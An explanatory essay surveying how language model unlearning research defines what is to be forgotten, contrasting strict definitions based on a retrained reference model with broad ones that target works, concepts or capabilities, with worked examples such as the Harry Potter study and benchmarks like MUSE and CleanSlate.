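# What language model unlearning surveys count as the thing to be forgotten

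## What unlearning means and what it can be aimed at

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine learning model so that it loses something it learned in training. The term first referred only to removing the effect of a person's data without discarding the model. If she asks a company to erase her data, deleting the stored copy doesn't change a model already trained on it. Researchers usually cite the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that people still debate how far, if at all, that article applies to models.

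People now use "unlearning" more broadly with language models, to mean stopping a model from reciting a novel, talking about a particular person, helping with a weapon or insulting its users. The target of an unlearning request is whatever the requester wants the model to lose, and surveys of the field differ over what can count as a target.

### How text gets into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and process an enormous collection of text in small batches. For each batch, they measure the model's error in predicting each next token, then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce that error. Fine-tuning continues this procedure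 on a smaller, chosen collection, such as questions paired with good answers or, in refusal training, harmful requests paired with refusals.

Fine-tuning a model takes far less compute than training it from scratch. Pretraining Meta's Llama2-7b took more than 184,000 GPU-hours. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) used about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning to try to make the same model forget the Harry Potter books. This difference largely explains why so much unlearning work consists of fine-tuning.

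Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain to lawyers that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, in a format quite unlike a database. No document has its own place in the weights, and it is hard to work out what a single document contributed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give several reasons. Nobody has a practical way to measure how one example changed the weights of a large network. The batches come in random order. Every update starts from the weights that all earlier updates left behind, so an early example has some effect on everything after it. Training can also end at any of many settings that fit the data about equally well, so two models with different weights may have had the same data.

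A text can still survive training almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But they extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the book's first few words. Even then, the weights hold the book as an unusually high probability for each next token, not as a stored file. If a model gives 90% probability to each of 50 successive tokens, it has only about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50, so reciting a long passage requires near-certainty at almost every token.

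Removing a book from a model requires changing the probabilities the model assigns to words, but the same weights also produce all its other text. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a passage in which Harry Potter introduces himself with the words "my name is". If a developer trains the model not to predict the next word, "Harry", the model may forget what usually follows "my name is" and still remember the novel.

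### The classical definition

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *Machine Unlearning*, illustrate a deletion request with a user, Alice, who is leaving a service. She identifies which training data she wants removed, and the provider then erases that data's contribution from the trained model.

The forget set F, which some surveys call the "unlearn set", is the part of the full training data D that must be removed. The retain set is the rest, D minus F. The retrained reference is the model the developer would get by running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning has worked if the altered model matches this reference.

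Since training involves chance, the retrained reference is strictly a distribution of models, covering all the ways the run might have gone, and the comparison is between distributions. Let θ<sub>u</sub> be the weights after unlearning, θ<sub>D∖F</sub> the weights after training on the retain set only, and 𝓛 the distribution of each. In slightly different letters, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for stricter use of the term, state the requirement as

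$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_u),\ \mathcal{L}(\theta_{D\setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

where Dist is some agreed measure of distance and τ is a tolerance. In exact unlearning the two distributions over weights are identical, so τ is zero. Approximate unlearning permits a gap of up to τ, and researchers may measure the gap in the weights or in behaviour, for instance in the answers to a given range of prompts.

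The obvious way to unlearn data exactly is to retrain the model without it. Bourtoule and colleagues devised a faster method called SISA training. The developer splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, saves checkpoints along the way and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. When Alice asks for her data to be removed, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, starting from the last checkpoint before her data was used. On two simple tasks, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 19.45 points, though starting from a network already trained on other data made that loss much smaller.

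SISA is little use for an existing language model because the developer has to split the data before training begins, as Lizzo and Heck (2026) point out in *Unlearning in LLMs*. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that the training data are often proprietary, so an outside auditor could not retrain the model even with the money to do it.

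Work on language models is therefore almost all approximate, but the word "approximate" is now used loosely. In its formal sense, approximate unlearning comes with a τ and a proof. Bogen and colleagues observe that nearly all the methods with such proofs were made for older kinds of model, not for ones that generate text. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on a forget set and then checks its answers has test scores but no τ. The fine-tuning may have suppressed an output without removing the influence behind it. *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether they suppress outputs or remove influence.

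### Six kinds of target

The classical definition presupposes that the requester can point to F. Many requests to language model developers do not begin with a set of documents at all. The literature contains at least six kinds of target:

- Individual training examples, such as one patient's record in the data behind a medical model.
- Copyrighted works, such as the Harry Potter novels.
- People and other entities. "Forget Stephen King" is an example from Yoon and colleagues, who add that it could refer to his biography, his books, quotations from them or adaptations.
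- Concepts. Bogen and colleagues use "Spiderman", which has no clean edge: a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character and still have photographs of people in Halloween costumes.
- Hazardous capabilities, such as skill at answering questions that bear on biological or chemical weapons.
- Unwanted behaviours, such as toxic replies or gender bias, both of which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) include in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

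Someone can find a patient's record in a dataset before training, but nobody can list the documents that made a model rude. For targets like rudeness, practitioners collect, write or generate examples to represent the target, and they call those a forget set too. Liu and colleagues state that a forget set need not belong to the training data. The term "retain set" is also used more loosely now, often for a sample of text whose effect on the model should be preserved. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a forget set built from such examples may leave out some of the records that taught the model what it is meant to forget.

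The benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods, divide along similar lines. Yoon and colleagues examine four. Two of them, TOFU and MUSE, supply a retrained reference. TOFU is built on invented authors, who cannot be in a model's training data until the experimenters add them, and MUSE is built on books and news articles. The other two supply no such reference. They are RWKU, which covers knowledge about real public figures, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

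### A worked example: "forget this novel"

Suppose a publisher writes to a developer and asks that its model forget a certain novel.

She may mean the file, in which case the forget set is the copy of the novel in the training data, along with any duplicates. A retrained reference is then well defined, as the model that the developer would get by training again without those copies. Nobody is likely to pay for that with a very large model, but researchers have built such a reference at small scale. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, started from a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data did not contain the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one copy on the novels plus articles from a fan wiki, and another on the wiki articles alone, which served as the reference. This was affordable because they repeated only the fine-tuning. Prompted with the opening of a passage, the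 model trained on the books scored 99.8 out of 100 for overlap with the real continuation, and the reference scored 14.3. On questions about the books, the scores were 59.4 and 28.9. The reference does not score zero, presumably because a sensible guess shares some words with the right answer and because the wiki covers some of the same material.

If the publisher is worried about quotation, deleting the file is not enough. Passages from a well-known novel also appear in reviews, essays and fan sites, so the forget set becomes every stretch of training text that reproduces the novel's words. A reference model can still be retrained without that text, but only after somebody has decided how many matching words make a quotation and searched all the training data for matches. Counting shorter matches as quotations would enlarge the forget set and change the reference model.

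Or she may want the model to know nothing of the plot. Summaries, encyclopaedia entries and forum arguments about the ending all contain the plot, often in words that the novel never uses. A search for matching text would miss them, and it takes judgement to decide whether an interview with the author belongs on the list of texts to remove. The developer could choose a list and retrain without those texts, which would give a reference for that list, but there is no single reference for "the plot". In practice, people put the novel's text, or question-and-answer pairs about it, into the forget set and hope that the effect carries over to everything else that reveals the plot.

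Finally, the publisher may want the model never to discuss the book. The forget set is then a collection of prompts about the novel, each paired with the unlearning response the developer wants, such as a polite refusal. These examples need not come from the training data, and no retrained model can serve as a reference, because deleting data from D would not by itself make a model decline questions about this book. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may still answer from other sources or make up something plausible. To decline reliably, a system must recognise the novel, so it must keep some information about it. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about output filters for Spiderman.

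These readings also give different results when measured. Lee and colleagues applied a variant of Eldan and Russinovich's method that adjusts the probabilities as the model generates text to their model trained on the books. The quotation score fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the reference, while the score on questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. The method removed most of the model's ability to quote the books but little of its knowledge of the plot.

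### What surveys do

Wang and colleagues searched for papers on unlearning in July 2024 and retrieved 972 before screening. Few developers who receive an unlearning request will read even a tenth of those. Surveys save them that reading by defining the problem, sorting the published methods, gathering the benchmarks and reporting what works.

The main surveys covering language models are recent. Xu's *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* dates from April 2024, and Liu and colleagues first circulated theirs the same year. Five more followed in 2025: Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (January), Geng and colleagues (February), *SoK* (June), Le-Khac and Truong (October), and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (October). The 2026 surveys include Lizzo and Heck (January), *Rethinking LLM Unlearning* by Xu, Du and colleagues (March), *LLM Unlearning for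 Cyber Defense* (July), and a second by Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (September).

A reader who picks a method from one of these also adopts its definition of success, and a different definition can reverse the verdict on the method. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, changes the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the Harry Potter books, it lowered both the quotation score and the question score to 0.0, the best possible result if unlearning means silence about the books. But it also lowered the score on the fan wiki, which the model was meant to keep, to 0.0, while the retrained reference scored 74.5. Gradient ascent missed the reference's results on all three scores, so it failed by any definition that requires matching the reference.

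A survey's choice of definition also affects how it describes other people's experiments. Eldan and Russinovich say they aim to imitate a model retrained without the unlearn target, a subset of its training data. Liu and colleagues describe the target of the same experiment as Harry Potter content wherever the model learned it, including from blog posts and news articles.

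## The view that the target is a defined set of training data

On the narrowest view, an unlearning request must specify a list of training examples, and any other way of making a model "forget" should be called something else. Yoon and colleagues defend this view in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They think it is useful to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or withhold information about a celebrity, but they object to calling this unlearning.

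This view matches the older usage of "unlearning". In two early papers, the thing to forget is a record that somebody can find and remove. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, introduced the term for reversing the effects of particular training data on a model, either because a user wanted privacy or because an attacker had planted bad examples. They measured "completeness" as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one gave the same prediction. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, started from an email telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data from UK Biobank, a collection of medical and genetic records on half a million people. They required the model after deletion to follow the same probability distribution as a model retrained without the withdrawn record, and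 suggested a relaxed version that allows a bounded distance between the two distributions.

### The argument for a strict definition

The argument begins with the forget set F. If F is a list of documents, anyone who has the list can check whether a given document is on it. "Forget that Paris is the capital of France" comes with no list, so it is unclear whether the model should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Similarly, "Forget bomb-making" might cover only assembly instructions or also a good deal of chemistry. Yoon and colleagues add that a more basic problem would remain even if a company wrote a precise rule about explosives, because the rule would still be the company's choice about what the model should say, and the company could have chosen differently.

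Defining F, the set of training data to be forgotten, also fixes the baseline, which is a model retrained on the remaining data. The baseline's output about Paris depends on that data and on chance in training, not on anyone's decision.

Unlearning then succeeds when the model's scores come close to those of the retrained baseline, whatever those scores are. The main practical consequence is that forgetting too much counts as a failure. In the MUSE benchmark's tests on the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent reduced the scores for quotation and knowledge to zero, so it missed the baseline, which scored above zero on both.

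The meaning of "unlearned" matters because a developer who uses the word may have removed a dataset's influence on the model or may only have blocked some answers. The person who asked for deletion cannot tell which. If she withdrew consent to the use of her data, or a licence to it has expired, blocking answers may not fulfil the developer's obligation to her. The model may also keep a skill it learned from the dataset long after it has stopped repeating the data.

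The argument is strongest where somebody has a claim on particular data. It is much less useful to a developer who wants a politer model and never had a defined set of training data, F, to forget. The strict definition doesn't apply to that project, so the project isn't a failure under it.

### Putting a number on "close"

The general definition of approximate unlearning leaves the measure of distance open. A common choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result. Take any set S of possible models. Let p be the probability that unlearning produces a model in S, and q the probability that retraining without F produces one. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every choice of S,

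$$p \le e^{\varepsilon} q + \delta$$

$$q \le e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta$$

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

Suppose S is the set of models that correctly complete a certain sentence from Alice's deleted record, with ε = 0.1 (so e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105) and δ = 0.01. Suppose also that 2% of retrained models complete the sentence anyway, by luck or from other sources. The first inequality then allows an unlearned model to complete it with a probability of at most 1.105 × 0.02 + 0.01, or about 3.2%. The second requires a probability of at least (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ 1.105, or about 0.9%, so an unlearning method whose models never complete the sentence fails the test.

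Looser tolerances can change whether a model passes. With ε = 1 and the same δ, the permitted range widens to between 0.4% and 6.4%. With δ = 0.02, the lower limit drops to zero and the silent model passes. For something as rare as reciting one person's record, the result depends heavily on δ, so a paper that reports only ε omits much of its claim.

The inequalities must also hold for every S. A tester who tries a thousand sentences may find a violation, but finding none doesn't establish the guarantee. In their conference slides, Yoon and colleagues concede that nobody can check indistinguishability directly. They argue that it is still a different goal from blocking outputs, even though it is hard to measure.

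### Five other things that people call unlearning

Yoon and colleagues distinguish five other uses of the word. We can compare them using a hypothetical forget set that contains a question about which school Harry Potter attends, with the answer "Hogwarts".

- Likelihood suppression lowers the probability that the model gives to the answer "Hogwarts". Gradient ascent is one example. The model may still reveal the same fact in other words, while a retrained model might give "Hogwarts" a fair probability because other documents mention it.
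- Representation obfuscation distorts the model's internal activity on such questions, or trains the model to spread its probability evenly over every token in its vocabulary. Retraining gives a model no reason to become evenly unsure. It might be confidently wrong.
- Knowledge editing trains the model to give a substitute answer, such as the name of another school, usually with a penalty for changing its answers to unrelated questions. A retrained model would hit on that particular substitute only by accident.
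- Behavioural refusal trains the model to reply "I don't know" or to decline. A retrained model may answer from the remaining data, answer in part, or fail without any such formula.
- Inference-time intervention leaves the weights alone. A filter catches the question or the answer, or extra text in the prompt steers the model away from it. If someone removes the filter, "Hogwarts" comes back.

The categories overlap, and one product may combine several of them. Yoon and colleagues say they sort the uses by intent, but they put Eldan and Russinovich's work under knowledge editing because it trains the model on replacement text, even though Eldan and Russinovich wanted to imitate a retrained model. The strict definition does not rule out using replacement text to match the retrained model. Gradient ascent would also count as machine unlearning if it brought the model within the agreed distance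 of the retrained one.

The kind of training is a poor guide on its own. The position paper's rule is better, which is to ask what guarantee a paper claims and what reference model it compares with. If a paper has no reference model and shows only that the model stopped giving certain answers, it has tested output control.

### The objection that nobody can retrain a large model

This view defines unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the target data, but almost nobody can afford that retraining. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (September 2026) still calls retraining computationally intractable for large language models. Even a developer with the money may lack a record of which data went into the model.

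Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach. They let researchers use a substitute for a retrained frontier model, provided they state what it is. The substitute could be a smaller model retrained without F, a repeat of the fine-tuning stage alone, or the last checkpoint from before F entered training. They say a researcher who has no such substitute should describe the work as non-disclosure, or by another accurate name.

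Several groups have achieved exact deletion in models with billions of parameters by planning for it before training. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built the largest of these models, with 37 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several parallel sub-networks called experts. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text and froze it. They then trained a separate expert on each of seven further datasets, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, alongside the frozen public model. Only the news expert learns from the news articles, so removing it removes the news data from the model without retraining. When they did this, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

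Deletion works only for whole datasets. To remove one article, a developer would have to retrain the news expert, which originally trained on 50 billion tokens. The trillion tokens used to train the public model can't be removed at all. In an optional last step, the developers tune the router with all the experts in place. This adapts the other experts' routing settings to the news expert's presence, and removing the expert doesn't undo the adaptation. The exact guarantee therefore applies only to the version without the tuning, which scored 51.3 on average across 31 tasks, against 52.4 with it.

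Other methods delete smaller pieces, but only from fine-tuning data. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each user's data, then added the weight changes together in one model. To forget a user, they recompute that user's weight change and subtract it. They merged up to 2,500 fine-tuned models this way, using models of 700 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and deletion took up to 250 times less computing than with other merging methods. The recomputed change has to match the original exactly, so the developer needs the same hardware and software. The developer also needs the user's data again, which is a problem if the company has already erased it.

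Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, avoid that last use of the data. They divide the fine-tuning data into slices and train small add-on layers on the slices in sequence. If a deletion request affects the third slice, they switch off the layers trained on that slice and all later slices. The model keeps running, though with less of its fine-tuning. They tested this on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

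*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) takes the most literal approach and reruns the training without the deleted examples. The original run logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves checkpoints. After a deletion request, the system returns to a checkpoint from before the first affected example and replays the log, replacing each deleted example with a blank of zero weight. On Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, the replay matched a separately run reference in all 2,775,208,960 values. The experiment used a single GPU with fixed software and covered only additional training of a released model, not its pretraining.

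Deleting a random 5% of the examples by replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run, which took 3,183. The replay must start before the earliest deleted example, so if m deleted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, it has to cover on average about m/(m + 1) of the run. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

In the same work, tests on a smaller model showed that leaving blanks in place of the deleted examples gave different final weights from regrouping the remaining examples into full batches, even though both runs trained on exactly D minus F. The strict definition's "model trained without F" is therefore ambiguous unless the batching method is specified. A definition in terms of distributions can accommodate this, but only if it specifies the training procedure in that much detail.

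These results answer the objection for data that a developer planned to be able to delete and either added after pretraining or kept in a separate module. They don't help with a novel in the pretraining data of an existing model. For that case, the position paper offers only honest labelling. If everybody followed its advice, few successes in large models would be called "unlearning", which Yoon and colleagues seem ready to accept.

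Exact deletion also does not remove existing copies of the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) showed that someone with the model from both before and after an exact deletion can compare the two and extract more of the deleted text than they could from the old model alone.

### The objection that the retrained model is the wrong standard

A person whose data is deleted perfectly may still dislike the result. Suppose the forget set contains the only accurate account of her career. A model retrained without it may still answer questions about her, but with a made-up employer or degree. Or suppose three newspapers carried the same story and only one asked for deletion. The story will still appear in the retrained model's output, so the editor who asked will see no sign of the deletion.

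Yoon and colleagues accept both points but say that they don't bear on the definition. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of F, not to guarantee that the model will answer truthfully or give no answer. A model that has lost its evidence can be expected to invent things. If the other two newspapers permit the use of their articles, the model may keep what it learned from them. Cao and Yang's 2015 measure already reflected this view, since it doesn't penalize an unlearned system for making the same mistake as the retrained one.

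This works as a reply about the meaning of a word. It is less satisfying for the woman with the invented employer, who presumably cares more about what the model tells people than about which counterfactual it matches. The position paper answers that she wants something further, a policy that the model should decline to discuss her, and that the developer should treat this as a separate job with its own test. A developer could do both by deleting the data and then training the model to decline. The finished model would no longer match the retrained reference on questions about her, and the developer would have to disclose this in a strict report.

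### Why a match doesn't prove that the data was left out

It is also hard to prove that data has been forgotten. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different data can produce the same weights. Training averages the weight adjustments computed from the examples in a batch. If Alice's record would raise a weight by 3 and Bob's would raise it by 1, the average is 2, and two other records that each raise it by 2 have the same effect. In a real network, the substitute batch has to match across all the weights at once, but the researchers proved that near-matches exist under realistic assumptions and found them for standard models and datasets.

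A dishonest developer could go through the log of a training run, replace every batch that contained Alice's record, and produce a plausible history in which her data never appears. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and compare it to repainting a friend's Lego bricks to look like someone else's instead of taking the castle apart to return them. By a test based only on weights, the developer would have unlearned Alice's data without changing the model.

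They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that definitions based on the finished model contradict themselves. This undermines any claim of successful unlearning that rests on comparing one set of weights with another. It is less of a problem for the definition that Yoon and colleagues use, which compares whole distributions under a fixed training procedure. Forging can imitate a distribution too, but only by changing how training picks its batches, which changes the procedure.

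Alice still can't see the procedure. She has at most a finished model and the developer's word. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions anchored to a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes a substitute that an auditor can test statistically on the model's outputs. Thudi and colleagues would rather have outsiders inspect the process, perhaps with cryptographic evidence that a particular computation ran. The replay logs in Abdullah X's system are a step toward this, because they record which procedure ran and on what data, along with digital fingerprints of the files. A malicious operator who controlled both the files and the fingerprints could still fake all of these records.

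## The view that the target is a work, a concept or a capability, wherever it was learned

On the broad view of unlearning, a request is proper if it names something the model should lose, wherever the model learned it. A publisher can ask for a model to stop reciting a novel, even if it usually can't say which files the model learned the novel from. An official worried about biological weapons can make a request without having any file in mind.

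Liu and colleagues base their survey on this view. They define unlearning in language models as removing both the influence of "unlearning targets" and the capabilities associated with them, while preserving performance on everything else. The target can be a set of data points, a concept or an area of knowledge. They think that removing the influence of data matters most for intellectual property and that removing capabilities is more practical for safety, though they call the two intertwined.

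### A forget set that stands for something larger

Liu and colleagues write the usual training objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in F}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in R}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, F is the forget set and R is the retain set. The loss ℓ measures the model's error in giving a certain response to the prompt x, and y<sub>f</sub> is the unlearning response, which the developer wants the model to give from now on. The number λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. Training pushes the model towards the new responses on F and holds it to the old ones on R. The formula doesn't include the original training data D, so a developer can train on prompts that were not in D.

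Liu and colleagues let the forget set, F, come from outside the training corpus because it is often infeasible to trace which training examples produced an output, and because the content people want removed is more likely to be a general concept than a fixed list of texts. A developer can fill F with training examples that represent the target well, text extracted from the model, or new examples written to fit a description. The model then has to generalise from these examples to others like them.

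In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a forget set for the habit of using deprecated functions, which are functions that a software library's maintainers have marked to tell programmers to switch to newer ones. The researchers collected real code that used the newer functions and asked each model to complete it five times. They kept an example only if the model produced the deprecated function, so they did not have to find the old code from which the model had learned the habit. This gave 3,043 forget examples for one model and 2,117 for another.

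Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were harder to unlearn, presumably because all the code the model had read still treated them as current. No document in that data was wrong when the developers collected it, and the functions became a target for unlearning only when their maintainers later advised against using them.

If F is only a sample of the target, something else has to define how far the forgetting should reach. Liu and colleagues call this the scope, a term they adapt from research on editing single facts in a model. Unlearning should change the model's answers to prompts inside the scope and leave its other answers as they were. They recommend testing hard cases on both sides of the boundary. Hard cases inside the scope include paraphrases, translations and questions that reach the target through several steps. Those outside it include closely related knowledge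 that should survive. For example, a model that has unlearned economics might still be expected to know econometrics.

When the reference is a model retrained without the data F, the retraining determines the scope of unlearning, meaning which answers change. Under the broad definition, someone has to choose that scope, and Liu and colleagues complain that earlier work often left it "underspecified".

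Somebody also has to choose the unlearning response, which can be a refusal, an empty answer or a substitute. Some methods specify no response and only train the model away from its old answer. Liu and colleagues worry that substitutes are hard to distinguish from the false statements that models already make up.

### Ways of sorting the requests

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* divides unlearning requests into two levels. Sample-level requests cover specific sequences of text, while entity-level requests cover everything connected with an entity, which may be concrete, such as a person or a book, or abstract, such as a bias or a capability. Developers usually turn an entity-level request into a sample-level one by collecting or generating samples about the entity. The survey describes entity-level requests as much harder, because entities are connected to one another and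 the model has to keep its knowledge of the related ones.

Sample and concept requests also give the provider different information. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, assume that a provider who receives a sample request can identify the samples, while one who receives a concept request knows only the concept. They use "potato" as an example and test whether it has been forgotten by generating questions about potatoes and checking that the answers differ greatly from the original ones. They class privacy requests mainly as sample requests, and requests about copyright or harmful content as concept requests.

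Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, list five types of request:

- A general request under data protection law, which need not take any particular form. Google's form for removing search results asks a person for the web addresses, the searches that lead to them and a reason. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be a list of prompts that bring out her private data, but since the model picks its words partly at random, she may never find the right prompts.
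- Item removal, for one or more data points. In a table an item is a row. In text it could be a sentence or a whole document, and a single token would usually be too small to mean anything.
- Feature or concept removal, for all information about a subject, however many documents it is spread over. Their example is the Harry Potter study.
- Class removal, which suits a face recognition system, where one class is one person. In a model that generates text, each class is a token in the vocabulary, so the idea carries over badly.
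- Task removal, for a skill such as summarising or writing code that the model acquired in fine-tuning.

A developer could use these types to classify a target as a concept and still not know which answers to change. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill this gap by describing a target with a "target event", which has three parts. The query scope is the range of prompts that might bring the target out, including disguised and translated ones. The preservation scope is the range of prompts on which the model should behave as before, with special attention to those close to the target. The presence criterion h is a function that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly the target shows up.

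With those in hand, they define a worst-case risk:

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}=\sup_{\Pi\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_u(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]$$

Each Π is one way of asking, 𝒬 is the set of all ways in the query scope, and P<sub>u</sub> is the model after unlearning. Suppose plain English questions reveal the target 1% of the time and Russian ones 30%. The worst-case risk is then at least 0.3, even if people rarely ask in Russian. Unlearning succeeds if this risk is below a chosen limit and the model has otherwise changed as little as possible.

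Feng and colleagues drop the retrained reference, and not only because of its cost. They say a model with weights close to the reference might still reveal the target, since the information can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact text is gone.

Their survey has five types of event, for single instances, identities, concepts or styles, relations, and behaviours. The other lists have no type for relations, where the target is a link between two things and the model is supposed to keep its knowledge of both.

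### The Harry Potter study

Eldan and Russinovich were in effect trying to remove a link of this kind. They wrote that they wanted the model to forget the connection between "Harry Potter" and "magic", but not the name. For every token in the books, they needed to estimate what a model that had never read the books would predict next, and they combined two ways of doing this.

They began by training a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to continue any sentence as a Harry Potter story. Tokens that gained in this copy are probably tied to the books. Let v be the list of scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The guess is

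$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and α was 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "his" at 6 after some phrase, and the further-trained copy scores them at 9 and 6. "Ron" drops to 8 − 5 × 1 = 3, "his" stays at 6, and "his" becomes the guess.

This fails where the original model is already almost certain, because further training then hardly raises the score for "Ron" and leaves almost nothing to subtract. So they also had GPT-4 go through passages from the books and suggest bland replacements for about 1,500 distinctive expressions, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They recorded the original model's predictions on the translated text, corrected them with the subtraction above, and then fine-tuned the model to make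 the corrected predictions on the untranslated text.

After about 150 training steps, the model answered the question of who Harry Potter was by describing a British actor, writer and director. It said his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while none of seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. The researchers warned that invented words like "Quidditch" may have made unlearning easier, and that the same method might not work on a textbook, which has fewer of them.

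The target of this experiment is less clear than the method. It was nominally a subset of the training data, which fits the narrow view, but Eldan and Russinovich had no access to the training data of Meta's model. Their forget set combined the books (2.1 million tokens) with about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries, so the model had presumably never seen nearly a third of it.

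They also treated general knowledge about Harry Potter in two ways. If the model forgot the Wikipedia article about the books, they called that an unwanted side effect, which further training could repair. But they counted it as a leak when the unlearned model still named Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools, even though they noted that their leaks showed no more than Wikipedia-level knowledge. They suspected that the forget set had left out things like the merchandise and the theme park. A model retrained on everything except the books would still have seen text about the theme park, and naming the school would not count as a failure for that model. The leak is a failure only if the target is Harry Potter in general, which is how Liu and colleagues describe the experiment.

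Later evidence on the choice of forget set gives the broad view some support. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) compared excerpts from the novels with textbook chapters about them that a language model had generated, and the generated chapters worked better. This suggests that the original text is not always the best thing to train on. The result makes sense if the target is knowledge of the stories, since a textbook states directly what a novel spreads over many pages.

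*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that a model trained to unlearn Harry Potter readily gave facts about the books when asked in Russian, so the scope of the unlearning was still too narrow.

### Choosing what to forget for a song

Eldan and Russinovich had the books as an obvious text to start from. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer has to work out the forget set from the request alone. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the American charts between 1970 and 2025, and 50 books. It deliberately targets only the words of a song or book. The model should stop reproducing them but keep its factual knowledge of what the work contains, which the benchmark tests with 12,088 questions.

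One way to test whether a model can recite a work is to give it 100 characters from the work and compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least one in a thousand.

Jha and colleagues found lines from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming answer that used them as filler text, and a review of a sandwich. In one corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models, matching five-word strings cover 94.2% of the song, and the matches come from at least 147 documents. Deleting only the pages from lyrics websites would miss most of them.

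A song can also contain text older than itself. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" came out after the corpus was complete, but the corpus contains about a fifth of the song's seven-word strings because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If his publisher asked a developer to make a model forget the song, a search for matching text would put the poem on the list.

In their main experiment, Jha and colleagues chose 50 works to suppress in each of six models. They built forget sets by searching large training corpora, either for documents that shared many words with the work or for exact matches. For comparison, they built another forget set directly from the passages that the final test would use. Real developers could not do this in general, but it shows what happens when no search is needed.

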